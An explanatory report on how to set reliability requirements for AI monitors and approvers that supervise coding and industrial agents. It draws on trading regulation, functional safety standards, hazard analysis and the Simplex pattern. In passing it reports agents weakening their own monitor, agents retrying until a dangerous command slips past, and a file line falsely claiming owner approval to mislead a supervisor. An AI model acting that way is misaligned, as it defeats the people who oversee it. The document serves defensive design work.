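Most of the checks that block trades compare a number with a limit. A firm may set the limit badly, or the software may have a bug, but people can agree on whether a number exceeds the limit. An AI approver often has no such number. It has to judge what the user meant, and two careful people might disagree about that.

The EU's trading rules do deal with this kind of judgement in one part, which requires firms to run an automated surveillance system that looks for signs of market manipulation. A trader who places large orders and then cancels them might be trying to mislead others, or might have changed their mind. The system need not be right every time, but the yearly review must consider how well it keeps down false positives and false negatives, and staff must compare its alerts with the firm's other trading before they decide what to do.

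The surveillance system also has much less authority than the order limits. It has until the next trading day to produce an alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to block anything. Trading law leaves immediate blocking mostly to simple limits, and gives uncertain judgements to a slower system backed by human investigators. The approver in Claude Code makes uncertain judgements like the surveillance system, but it can block actions immediately, as the order limits do. This is a reason to ask for more evidence about its error rates than a yearly review would provide.

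Simple limits can still help with AI agents. A bank could cap the number of records an agent may delete in an hour or the amount it may pay out in a day, regardless of what the approver allows. With a cap of 100 records, a mistaken approval could lead to the loss of at most 100 records in the first hour. But such a limit would not detect an agent that sent a single confidential file to the wrong person.

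### Duties that could carry over

An article in the National Law Review proposes that a company with a highly autonomous AI system should name a senior person responsible for its conduct, as brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. This person would need the authority to pause or restrict the system, and enough understanding to know when to do so. Naming a responsible person would also suit AI systems that supervise other AI systems. EU trading firms must already have a designated person authorise any new algorithm or substantial update, and they must record who made each change, who approved it and when.

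The people who run an agent have reason to weaken a monitor that slows them down, and an agent with access to the monitor's code may weaken it too, as OpenAI's coding agents did. A rule modeled on the broker's exclusive control would let only a separate team change the monitor's settings.

The EU's rule on exceptions to trading controls would also work well for AI agents. If a trading firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. The firm's risk management function must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. By contrast, a user of a coding agent can turn off the permission checks for a whole session. Requiring both approvals for each exception would be excessive for someone writing a game at home, but reasonable for a bank that lets an agent change its live payment system.

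However, the trading rules do not address whether a supervising system makes the same mistakes as the system it supervises, which matters a great deal for AI. A fixed limit of 10,000 shares does not depend on a trader's judgement, but a language model can make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors, even if a separate team runs it and a separate company sells it, because developers often train their models on similar data. Organisational separation is therefore necessary but probably not enough.

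Yearly testing suits a limit that rarely changes, but it would be too infrequent for an AI monitor. Developers release new models several times a year, and a monitor that works on one agent may miss more misconduct by another. The EU rules provide a better trigger by requiring a new test whenever the trading system changes substantially. For an AI monitor, a substantial change to either the monitor or the agent should require a new test. A stress test that doubles the traffic would show whether the monitor can keep up, but not whether its verdicts are correct.

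A trading firm must keep records that link every order to an algorithm and to the trader, trading desk or client responsible. Otherwise, it could not cancel a faulty program's orders without cancelling others too. Equivalent records for AI agents would link each action to a particular agent and to the person who requested the work, which is difficult when an orchestrator has passed the task through several subagents.

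### Duties that fit less well

The kill function is only a partial model for stopping an AI agent. It cancels orders that nobody has accepted yet, and the firm can usually sell what it has already bought, though perhaps at a loss. Stopping an AI agent also prevents further actions, but it can't undo some earlier ones, such as posting a private file on a public website. A sudden shutdown can also cause harm, so the EU rules require firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database would require similar care.

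The five-second limit on alerts would be hard to apply to every AI monitor. A program can compare a price with a limit almost instantly, but a language model that investigates an agent's full history needs longer. A universal five-second rule might push companies towards quick, crude monitors that miss more problems. It would make more sense to base the time limit on how soon the harm could occur, and to require systems to block an action before it happens where even a five-second delay would be too long.

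### Oversight while the system runs

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, argue that regulators need to change how they supervise companies that use autonomous AI. Regulators now mostly look back at information the companies have given them. The paper proposes that people should be able to observe an AI system while it operates. Reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and documentation. There would also be clear routes for escalating problems and possibly authority to suspend the system if monitoring revealed something serious.

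The paper does not specify who would have the authority to suspend a system, or how bad the evidence would have to be. A company's own risk team could act quickly but might hesitate to stop a profitable service. A regulator would have less to lose from a suspension but would not know as much about what might break.

Reed and colleagues think this kind of oversight would be practical only with automation, and they expect supervisory AI systems to do most of it. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA. It recommends that the regulator develop its own supervision with AI agents, which would make the FCA depend on supervising systems too.

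The paper proposes no specific requirements for those systems. Its general standard is that an AI system should make decisions at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This is a sensible starting point for many tasks, but it could be far too low a standard for a monitor. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few dangerous commands that an approver that refused only 20% of them would have done better.

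A better benchmark would be a person with enough time, knowledge and attention to judge each action properly. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues cite, similarly compares self-driving vehicles with "careful and competent human drivers" rather than average ones.

Even a monitor that met this higher standard could create a risk across an industry. A human reviewer's mistake usually affects one company, but if many banks used the same monitoring model, they could all miss the same problem at once. Reed and colleagues warn that AI content monitors might converge on the same wrong view, and that finance depends on a small number of model and cloud providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial sector by the end of 2026. These tests could include the failure of a monitor that several banks share.

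## How does safety engineering set the strictness of requirements for a monitor?

Trading rules set how often a firm must test its controls, but not how reliable the controls must be. Safety engineers in chemical plants, factories and railways decide how reliable a safeguard must be by estimating how often a dangerous event would happen without it and how often they can tolerate that event. The difference is the *risk reduction* that the safeguard must provide. If engineers rely on a monitor for some of that reduction, they treat it as safety equipment, and the more reduction they claim for it, the stricter its requirements are.

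A chemical tank might have a control system that keeps the pressure within limits and a separate monitor that opens a relief valve if the pressure rises too far. If the plant would be safe enough without the monitor, a fault in the monitor leaves the plant no more dangerous than its engineers planned for. But if the plant relies on the monitor so that it can have thinner tank walls or operate without a person watching the gauge, the same fault could kill people. The danger from a fault therefore depends on how much the plant relies on the monitor, even when the device is the same.

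Much of the method comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it. For the tank, the first requirement might be that the valve opens within two seconds of the tank reaching a certain pressure, and the second that it fails to do so no more than once in 1,000 times. Integrity levels grade the second requirement, which can come from a risk assessment.

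### Four integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each allows a tenth of the failures of the level below. The standard measures failure in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act (each such occasion is a *demand*). PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial electronics, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. For an emergency valve that opens once in ten years, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand, because the valve has to work on that one occasion. For a function in frequent or continuous use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, because almost any failure will soon coincide with a dangerous situation.

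| Level | Rare use: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

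Even SIL 1 equipment in constant use should have a dangerous failure less than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the limit applies to the whole chain of parts, whose hourly failure rates add up. If the camera and brakes in a robot's safety stop account for 60% of the dangerous failure rate that SIL 2 allows, the model that recognises people may account for only the other 40%.

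IEC 61508 requires more than a low failure rate for each level. It also sets minimum amounts of redundancy and prescribes how a company must specify, build and check the system, with stricter methods at higher levels. These methods matter most for software. A relay wears out at random, at a rate engineers can estimate, but a program with a bug fails whenever the conditions that trigger the bug occur. This is a *systematic failure*, which engineers can remove only by changing the design or some other part of how people make or use the system. A classifier that misses a dangerous command because its training never covered that kind of command also has a systematic failure. A model that misses one in 500 test cases therefore doesn't qualify for SIL 2 on that figure alone.

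### One accident in 500 years

For a rarely used function, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the required level from two rates: how often the function has to act (*d*) and how often the dangerous event may still happen (*h*). The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is

*p* = *h* / *d*.

Suppose a machine would cause a serious accident once a year without a monitor, and its owner can tolerate one such accident in 500 years. Then *d* is 1 a year and *h* is 1/500 a year, so *p* is 1/500. The monitor may fail on at most one demand in 500, a requirement in the SIL 2 band.

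A monitor that missed 20% of the dangerous events would let an accident happen every five years on average, 100 times as often as the owner can tolerate. It would reduce the risk only fivefold, and even SIL 1 requires at least a tenfold reduction. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, lets a plant claim more than that, up to a tenfold reduction, for an ordinary control system that was not built as safety equipment. Other safeguards would have to supply the remaining 100-fold reduction.

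The comparison is only illustrative. The 20% miss rate is close to the 17% that Anthropic measured on real dangerous actions, but an AI monitor's miss rate is much less stable than a relay's failure rate. Some missed actions do no harm, because another safeguard catches them or the command fails. IEC 61508 also concerns harm to people, property and the environment, whereas a coding agent mostly endangers data.

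### Monitors in constant use

The assumption of one dangerous event a year is also far too low for many busy agents. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor then has to catch about one dangerous action an hour, or nearly 9,000 a year, so the continuous-use bands clearly apply. If it misses 20% of them, a dangerous action gets through about every five hours. To meet SIL 1, it could miss at most one dangerous action in 100,000.

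If the company ran ten times as many agents, the limit would be one in a million. A monitor that is safe enough for a single developer may therefore not be safe enough for a large company, even with the same miss rate.

Few people would demand SIL 1 of a monitor whose misses waste an afternoon's work. The calculation matters more when the agent controls something physical, such as the dosing pump at a waterworks. The waterworks can also reduce the number of dangerous doses that get through by using a better agent with the same monitor. If the agent proposed a dangerous dose once a month instead of once an hour, about 1/730 as many would get through, provided the monitor was just as good at catching those that remained.

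### Splitting a requirement between a function and its monitor

Carmakers have their own version of the standard, ISO 26262, whose levels run from A, the least strict, to D. It lets a manufacturer split a strict requirement between two parts of a system, which is called *decomposition*. Suppose a car must never accelerate without a command, and the risk analysis puts this requirement at level D. The manufacturer can build the whole acceleration system to level D, build the acceleration system and a monitor to level B each, or build the monitor to level D and the acceleration system to ordinary quality standards. If the requirement is split, each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. The standard recommends giving the monitor the higher level, since a monitor is usually smaller and simpler than the function it watches.

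This approach looks attractive for AI because a manufacturer could leave a complicated driving model without a safety level and put the strict requirement on a small monitor. It works much less well if the monitor is itself a large language model.

The manufacturer may split a requirement between two parts of the system only if they are sufficiently independent. It has to analyse whether a single cause could disable both, and whether a failure in one could spread to the other. Two copies of the same program would fail this analysis because they contain the same bugs.

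A small overlap between the driving model's failures and the monitor's can cancel most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the driving model makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, the monitor misses a dangerous error on one trip in a million. But if one in ten of the driving model's errors comes from something that also blinds the monitor, such as fog, the rate rises to about one trip in 10,000. Improving the monitor in clear weather would barely lower that rate.

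The 500-year example needs the same caution. A fivefold reduction from an AI monitor and a 100-fold reduction from another safeguard combine into a 500-fold reduction only if the two fail independently, which two language models with similar blind spots would not. A company that wants credit for both would have to show that their misses rarely coincide, which it can't do from their separate miss rates alone.

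### AI in safety functions

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 date from when engineers wrote down what a program should do before they built it. A machine-learning model instead gets much of its behaviour from data. In January 2024 the IEC and ISO, another international standards body, published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. According to the report, mature safety standards did not cover AI when it was published, and some explicitly forbade its use.

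The report gives an example scheme that classifies AI by two factors. The first is its *usage level*, which depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automatic decisions | A model that stops a robot when it sees a person |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make automatic decisions | A model that tells engineers that a sensor is wearing out |
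| B1 | Helps only to develop a safety system that can make automatic decisions | A model that helps to write the software for a safety stop |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a safety system that cannot make automatic decisions | A model that helps to write the software for a warning light |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that reduces how often a safety stop has to act |
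| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A chatbot in a sandbox on the same computer |

Level C includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The tank monitor that nobody counted on would belong here if it used AI. If the plant's operators then thinned the tank walls because of the monitor, it would move to Level A1 without any change to its software.

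The second thing is the *technology class*, which depends on whether engineers know how to show that the AI is safe. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, such as more testing. For Class III, when the report was published, there was no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III. A language model that judges whether a user meant to authorise a deletion would probably be in Class III, because nobody can fully specify the right answers in advance.

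The scheme therefore offers no approved way for Class III technology to reach any usage level from A1 to C, which leaves only Level D, where the AI cannot affect safety. Levels A to C also assume that the model stops learning before it goes into use, so a monitor that kept learning from the warehouse would fall outside them, whatever its miss rate.

TR 5469 allows engineers to use AI in a monitor for another AI system, but they have to justify that choice based on how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. The report lists ways to make redundant AI systems more diverse, including using separate teams and different training data, labelling rules, sensors and kinds of AI.

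ISO and the IEC are working on a successor that will contain requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI that helps to develop or verify safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a document to use alongside the existing functional safety standards, so the integrity levels will probably stay. Part 3, which gives examples of how to apply the requirements, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

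### Can anyone assess how strong an AI safeguard is?

An integrity level is useful only if someone can tell whether a monitor meets it. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report commissioned by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety consultancy Adelard argues that anyone is very unlikely to build enough confidence in an AI component by itself, so the argument for safety has to rest mainly on the system around it. Adelard also has doubts about monitors, which it divides into three kinds.

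*Environment monitors* check whether an AI system is working under conditions it can handle. A driving model trained in daylight might need one to recognise dusk. But a monitor that spots unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from the same sort of data as the system it protects, so it has many of the same problems. Adelard concludes that nobody should rely heavily on monitors to catch errors of this kind.

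*Health monitors* look for signs of trouble inside the AI system, such as low confidence. OpenAI's activation probes do something similar. Adelard warns that a model's confidence value is at best an approximation, which people should not treat as a probability or use in reliability calculations. If an approver outputs 99.8% confidence that a command is safe, its owner cannot put 0.2% into the formula *p* = *h* / *d* and claim SIL 2.

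*Behaviour monitors* compare what the AI system does with limits that engineers know to be safe. These monitors are the easiest to assess, especially when the limit is simple, such as a maximum opening for a valve. But narrow limits reduce the benefit of using AI. TR 5469 describes the extreme case, in which the limits are so tight that the AI does little more than imitate them.

Adelard is more optimistic when ordinary software can check answers that AI is good at finding. An AI system might propose 1,000 designs for a cooling system, most of them bad, while a conventional simulation rejects those that would overheat. The AI can fail most of the time without making the plant less safe, because the safety requirement applies to the simulation, which engineers know how to assess. A bank could similarly check that its accounts still balance after an agent changes the payment software, though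 this would not detect an agent that leaked account data.

Any assessment also goes out of date. Adelard points out that changing a model's data or training can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, so test results apply only to the version tested. Results can also stop applying when the surroundings change. In *Putting Limits On What AI Systems Can Do*, an older Semiconductor Engineering article, Dirk Mayer of the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS says that even when engineers know an algorithm's error rates on one machine, they have to start the analysis from scratch on another. He also says that customers want a certified failure rate, and he doubts that AI algorithms can meet such requirements.

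The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a paper that objects to the popular word "guardrails". The university asks whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, particularly from general-purpose AI. The word suggests a barrier of known strength. Engineers rate road barriers by crashing vehicles of a known weight into them at a known speed and angle, and drivers can rely on the results because vehicles do not adapt to get past a barrier. A company that calls its output filter a guardrail should be able to state what the filter stops, how often it does so, and under what conditions it was tested.

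### Faults that adapt

Perhaps the most serious objection to using integrity levels for AI monitors is that the levels suit faults that do not respond to the monitor. A stuck valve behaves the same whether or not a sensor detects it, but an AI agent that meets a refusal often tries another way to finish its task. It can arrive at a command that the monitor misses without intending to deceive anyone.

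Suppose a monitor misses 20% of dangerous commands and an agent keeps trying different commands to the same end. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 49% within three attempts and 89% within ten. Claude Code limits this problem by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row, but does not remove it. Training can have a similar effect over a longer period. If an agent earns rewards only for tasks it completes, and a monitor stops some of its shortcuts, training will favour the shortcuts that the monitor misses. A miss rate measured before the training would then be far too low.

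Some engineers would still use the grading. Raik Brinkmann, then chief executive of the chip-verification company OneSpin, told Semiconductor Engineering that the best way to control AI is a second system that acts as a safety mechanism, as in functional safety today. He accepted that nobody can fully control AI but thought the risk could still be reduced. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are similarly cautious in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They acknowledge that the case for an AI system's safety has gaps that the case for a conventional system does not, and suggest that combining extensions to existing methods may partly close them.

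Safety standards also address adversaries to some extent. TR 5469 covers inputs that an attacker has designed to fool a model, and according to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of TS 22440 includes general considerations on how security threats affect safety. These provisions are closer to the problem of an outside attacker than to that of an agent that learns to evade a monitor, but they show that functional safety can deal with more than worn-out parts.

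The reply seems right about the principle and weaker on the numbers. Greater reliance on a monitor should require stronger evidence that it works, whether its failures are random or not. But *p* = *h* / *d* gives a misleading answer if *p* rises each time the agent tries again. A company could partly correct for this by measuring how often a persistent agent eventually gets a dangerous action through, instead of how often the monitor misses a single command. Until then, it would be safer to assume the monitor provides no risk reduction and put the strict requirement on something that does not depend on judgement. For example, a waterworks could use a pump that physically cannot deliver a fatal dose, however many times the agent requests one.

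## How should a supervising system be designed to avoid unintended behaviour?

Most supervising systems have to exercise judgement, unlike a pump that cannot deliver a fatal dose, and their designers have to work out beforehand how they might go wrong. A safeguard can also create dangers. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a fire suppression system, which makes fires less dangerous but adds the danger that it might fail. Engineers look for such problems through *hazard analysis*, preferably before they build anything.

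### Four kinds of unsafe control action

One established method, *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the *hazards*, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram showing who controls what and which information each controller gets back. For each action a controller can take, such as blocking a command, they then consider four ways it could cause a hazard. The table applies these to a model that approves a coding agent's commands.

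| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The approver lets the agent delete a live database |
| Given when harmful | The approver blocks the second half of a database move, after the agent has removed the old copy |
| Given at the wrong time | The approver blocks an upload after the private file has already left the computer |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The approver lifts a freeze on the agent while a dangerous program is still running, or keeps the freeze on while an urgent security fix waits |

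The first two rows correspond to misses and false alarms, although an ordinary false alarm rate counts a false alarm that wastes a minute the same as one that leaves a database half-moved. Neither rate measures timing. In a typical test, an approver gets full marks for the right verdict, even if in real use the verdict would arrive after the command had run.

The last kind arises only with continuous actions, such as a freeze. Permission can also last too long. For example, an approver might treat a user's consent to deleting one folder as consent to further deletions for the rest of the session.

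Analysts look for causes of unintended behaviour at every point in the control loop. Suppose an agent deletes a live database that the approver, the system that checks its commands, should have protected. The approver may have known that the database was live but misread what the user wanted. An out-of-date record may have listed the database as a test copy. The approver may have correctly blocked the command, but the message got lost and the agent's software carried on without it. Or the block may have arrived, but a program that the agent had started earlier deleted the database anyway. A better model would probably help only with the misread request. Fixing the other causes requires accurate records, software that waits for an answer, and a block that covers everything the agent has started.

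### STPA applied to an AI developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried STPA and two related methods on a hypothetical AI developer whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They based the company on published documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and assumed that it already had sandboxes, monitors and human code review. They were most concerned about people losing the ability to limit, check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

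STPA led them to eight hazards, which they turned into constraints on the design. Three of these apply directly to supervising systems:

- Safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- Overseers must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before the agent can complete it.
- Monitoring tools, test criteria and training data must stay independent of the supervised system.

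The speed requirement is hard to meet. If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach a person, an agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken another 180 actions by then. Where monitors cannot keep up, Carlucci and colleagues would slow the agent down or hold back its output. Slowing the agent removes much of the benefit of using one. Holding back its output preserves more of that benefit, because the agent can still write code at full speed and only the finished change waits for review.

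It is hard to say when a safeguard "matches" a model's capabilities, because the two have no common unit. A company could measure the monitor's miss rate on each new agent before release. If the rate had risen, the company would have to improve the monitor or, as the paper proposes, restrict the agent to work the existing safeguards can cover.

The paper's second method, *systems-theoretic early concept analysis*, looks for gaps in a plan. The developers' documents describe command filters and sandboxes in some detail, but do not identify who writes the rules these safeguards enforce. They identify someone who can widen a model's deployment before a full audit, but no one who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

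The *functional resonance analysis method* is a way to examine how ordinary variation could add up to an accident when nothing has failed. Over a year, the same pressure to work faster might lead a company to grant more exceptions to its permission rules, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers. Each decision could be sensible, but they all loosen control at the same time. A new model can also suddenly create a gap in monitoring if the company tuned its monitors to the old one.

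These findings are more useful as questions for a designer than as evidence about real companies. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how people are supposed to work, did not confirm that any of the hazards occur, and did not rank them. Other analysts might have drawn the diagram differently. A language model generated about 250 ways losses could happen, and another instance of the same model grouped them into about 30 types, so the list may reflect what such models tend to produce. The functional resonance method also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to get around the controls.

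Their table of unsafe control actions has no entries for actions stopped too soon or continued too long, probably because most of the actions they considered, such as shutting down an agent, happen once. But they also considered changes to an agent's permissions, and someone could easily restore permissions too early.

### Independence

Suppose a coding agent makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 actions, and its supervising system misses 10% of dangerous errors. If the misses are unrelated to which errors the agent makes, 1 action in 10,000 results in an undetected error. But that 10% may have been measured on other agents' errors. If the supervising system misses 60% of the errors this agent makes, 6 actions in 10,000 do.

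The gap could come from a common cause. Let *c* be the share of the agent's errors whose cause also blinds the supervising system completely, and let *m* be its miss rate on the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

With *m* at 10%, the overall rate reaches 60% when *c* is about 56%. If the company buys a better supervising system that halves *m* to 5%, the number of uncaught errors falls only from 6 to about 5.8 in 10,000. If it instead makes half of the shared errors as easy to catch as the others, the number falls to 3.5. In this example, finding out what both systems get wrong is therefore far more useful than a general improvement to the supervising system.

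Different causes of shared failure need different remedies. Two copies of one model may misjudge the same command, so a company might use a supervising model from another developer. That model may be weaker or cost more, and it would have access to the company's private code. It may also have been trained on much of the same data, and experiments have not yet settled how often related models share errors.

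Even two very different models will fail together if they rely on the same wrong information. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a car's safety system shares the main driving system's picture of the road, it cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture. They suggest separate sensors, or simpler software that reads the same sensors and treats everything it finds as an obstacle. Similarly, an approver could query the database server to find out whether a database is live instead of relying on the agent's description. But two pictures of the world will sometimes conflict, and some of those conflicts will be false alarms.

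People can also be a common cause of failure. If one team writes the instructions for both the agent and the approver, it may build the same mistaken assumption into both. A separate team writing the approver's instructions is less likely to repeat the mistake, but it will know less about the work and take longer to make changes.

Even with all these precautions, a company may not know how independent its systems are. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers have no feasible way to establish that two systems fail independently, because some situations are inherently hard and may cause both to fail. They think engineers can still gain modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is missing. In the example above, collecting 100 of the agent's real errors would require checking about 100,000 actions without using the supervising system.

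Rare errors make this harder still. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving car safety, that compares two systems. The first has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will probably have seen every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. A supervising system that catches every error seen so far could therefore miss most future errors.

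### Controlling what the supervising system reads

A supervising system can also lose its independence because of what it reads. METR's AI analysts tended to side with the agent. Carlucci and colleagues expect human reviewers to do much the same when they receive an agent's code together with its explanation, even if the reviewers are careful and have plenty of time.

Someone could also mislead a supervising system on purpose. For example, they could put a sentence in a file for the system to read, claiming that the owner has already approved a deletion. A language model receives both instructions and evidence as text, so it can confuse one with the other.

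Anthropic's approver avoids part of this problem because it never sees file contents or the agent's explanations. A designer can show the supervising system even less, giving it only a few fixed facts such as the command, its destination and the user's own words. Limiting the system's answers to "allow", "block" or "ask a person" also helps, because a hidden instruction then cannot make it do anything else. But a wrong "allow" may be all an attacker needs, so the most dangerous actions should also have to pass a check that reads no free text.

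A supervisor that doesn't see an agent's reasoning will sometimes miss problems that the agent's actions alone don't show. One compromise would be to have the supervisor judge an action twice, first without the reasoning and then with it, and to send a person the cases where the two verdicts differ. This roughly doubles the computation and makes sense only for actions where the second check is worth the delay.

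### Narrow authority and fixed rules

STPA gives a practical reason to keep a supervising system's authority narrow, since each added power can go wrong in up to four ways. An approver that can only allow or block commands might let a bad one through or stop a good one. If it can also rewrite commands, it might turn a good one into a bad one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating the parts of a system that prevent harm from the parts that do its ordinary work, so that the part that needs the strongest evidence stays small.

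A supervising system should also have only the access it needs. An approver needs to read a proposed command, but it rarely needs a password that would let it change the database. With such narrow access, a supervising system cannot repair the problems it finds. It might detect that an agent has left a database only partly moved, but it could only alert someone. An orchestrator needs broad authority to do its job, so a designer would have to send its riskier instructions through a separate approver.

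A designer could also let the supervising system tighten restrictions by itself but require a person to loosen them. This would fill the gap Carlucci and colleagues found, where the documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. However, needless restrictions would build up if people were slow to remove them. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that wrongful interventions erode trust, which makes people less likely to issue or obey a justified one later.

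The supervising system should not be able to change its own rules. If it could add an exception every time a user complained, it would gradually stop enforcing the rules users complain about most. The supervised agent can also change the rules indirectly. For example, if a coding agent tends to write tests that ignore empty inputs, the company's standard tests will ignore them too as more of the agent's code enters its software. A reviewer that compares new code with old will then find nothing unusual. Carlucci and colleagues call this *codebase saturation*. To counter it, a company needs some tests that the agent did not write.

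A supervising system can suggest changes to its rules for a named person to accept or reject. That person also has to keep the rules up to date, because fixed rules work less well when the agent changes. Giving every exception an end date would help, because somebody would then have to justify renewing the exception.

### Safe states

A designer has to decide what happens when the supervising system is unsure, refuses to answer or stops working. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a train that halts when something fails, which is inconvenient but leaves the train in a *safe state*. For a system that approves an agent's commands, the obvious equivalent is to run a command only after a clear "allow". If the software treats a missing response as approval, the agent can run any command when the approving system crashes.

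Stopping all agents whenever the approver is unavailable can be expensive. An approver that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. Engineers at a company that depends on its agents may switch the approver off to keep them running, which is worse than a brief outage. A better safe state would let the agents keep reading files and writing code inside a sandbox, but not reach outside it until the approver returns. Carlucci and colleagues similarly allow for a limited mode with closer oversight when an agent faces a problem outside the range the company has tested.

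Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can do damage too. An agent that moves a database should copy the records, check the copy and only then delete the original, so that the approver can stop it before the deletion without losing data. The stop must also work if the agent ignores it. Carlucci and colleagues include shutdowns that need the program's cooperation in their list of failures.

Stopping an AI system that controls a waterworks is unsafe if untreated water then flows to people's homes. A backup, preferably much simpler than the AI system that failed, has to keep adding the treatment chemical.

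### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers have a design for this situation called *Simplex*, which they first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller is simple and can handle dangerous situations, often by just stopping. A monitor selects which one is in control.

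At the waterworks, an AI system might adjust the dose continually to save chemicals, while a conventional controller with a cautious fixed formula serves as a backup. The monitor calculates how each proposed dose would affect the water. If the result could fall outside the permitted range, the conventional controller takes over. The monitor can return control to the AI system once the water is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. If it returns control too early, the two controllers may keep switching back and forth.

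The monitor must switch to the safe controller early enough to prevent an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, its brakes take a quarter of a second to engage, and it then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels half a metre before the brakes engage and another metre (2² / (2 × 2)) before it stops. The monitor has to act while a person is still at least 1.5 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors and the person's own movement. A larger margin makes the robot safer but stops it more often. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) make the same point about fallbacks in general in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. Such fallbacks suit many kinds of AI system but limit what the AI can do.

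Simplex is attractive for AI because nobody has to understand the high-performance controller. A variant called Black-Box Simplex is meant for controllers whose internal workings are unavailable. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice language models give in industry, cites it as a precedent for treating a capable model as untrusted at the moment its advice would take effect.

The pattern is harder to apply to a coding agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the transfer "non-trivial" and an open question, because language-model agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware or explicit errors of logic. A robot's monitor can calculate a stopping distance, but no formula can calculate how close a careless command is to causing a disaster. A coding agent also has no all-purpose safe controller,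 because some of its actions cannot be undone.

### The case for assured runtime checks

Bloomfield and Rushby give the most developed argument for putting something simpler than AI in charge of safety. They begin with the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. The standard for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one in a billion hours, and showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take about 115,000 years.

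Aircraft makers meet the standard because they also understand how their systems work. If engineers have studied a design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure they can expect roughly another 10*n*. Nobody understands large neural networks well enough to start with that sort of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend *guards*, which are conventionally built and verified components that check the AI system's behaviour as it runs.

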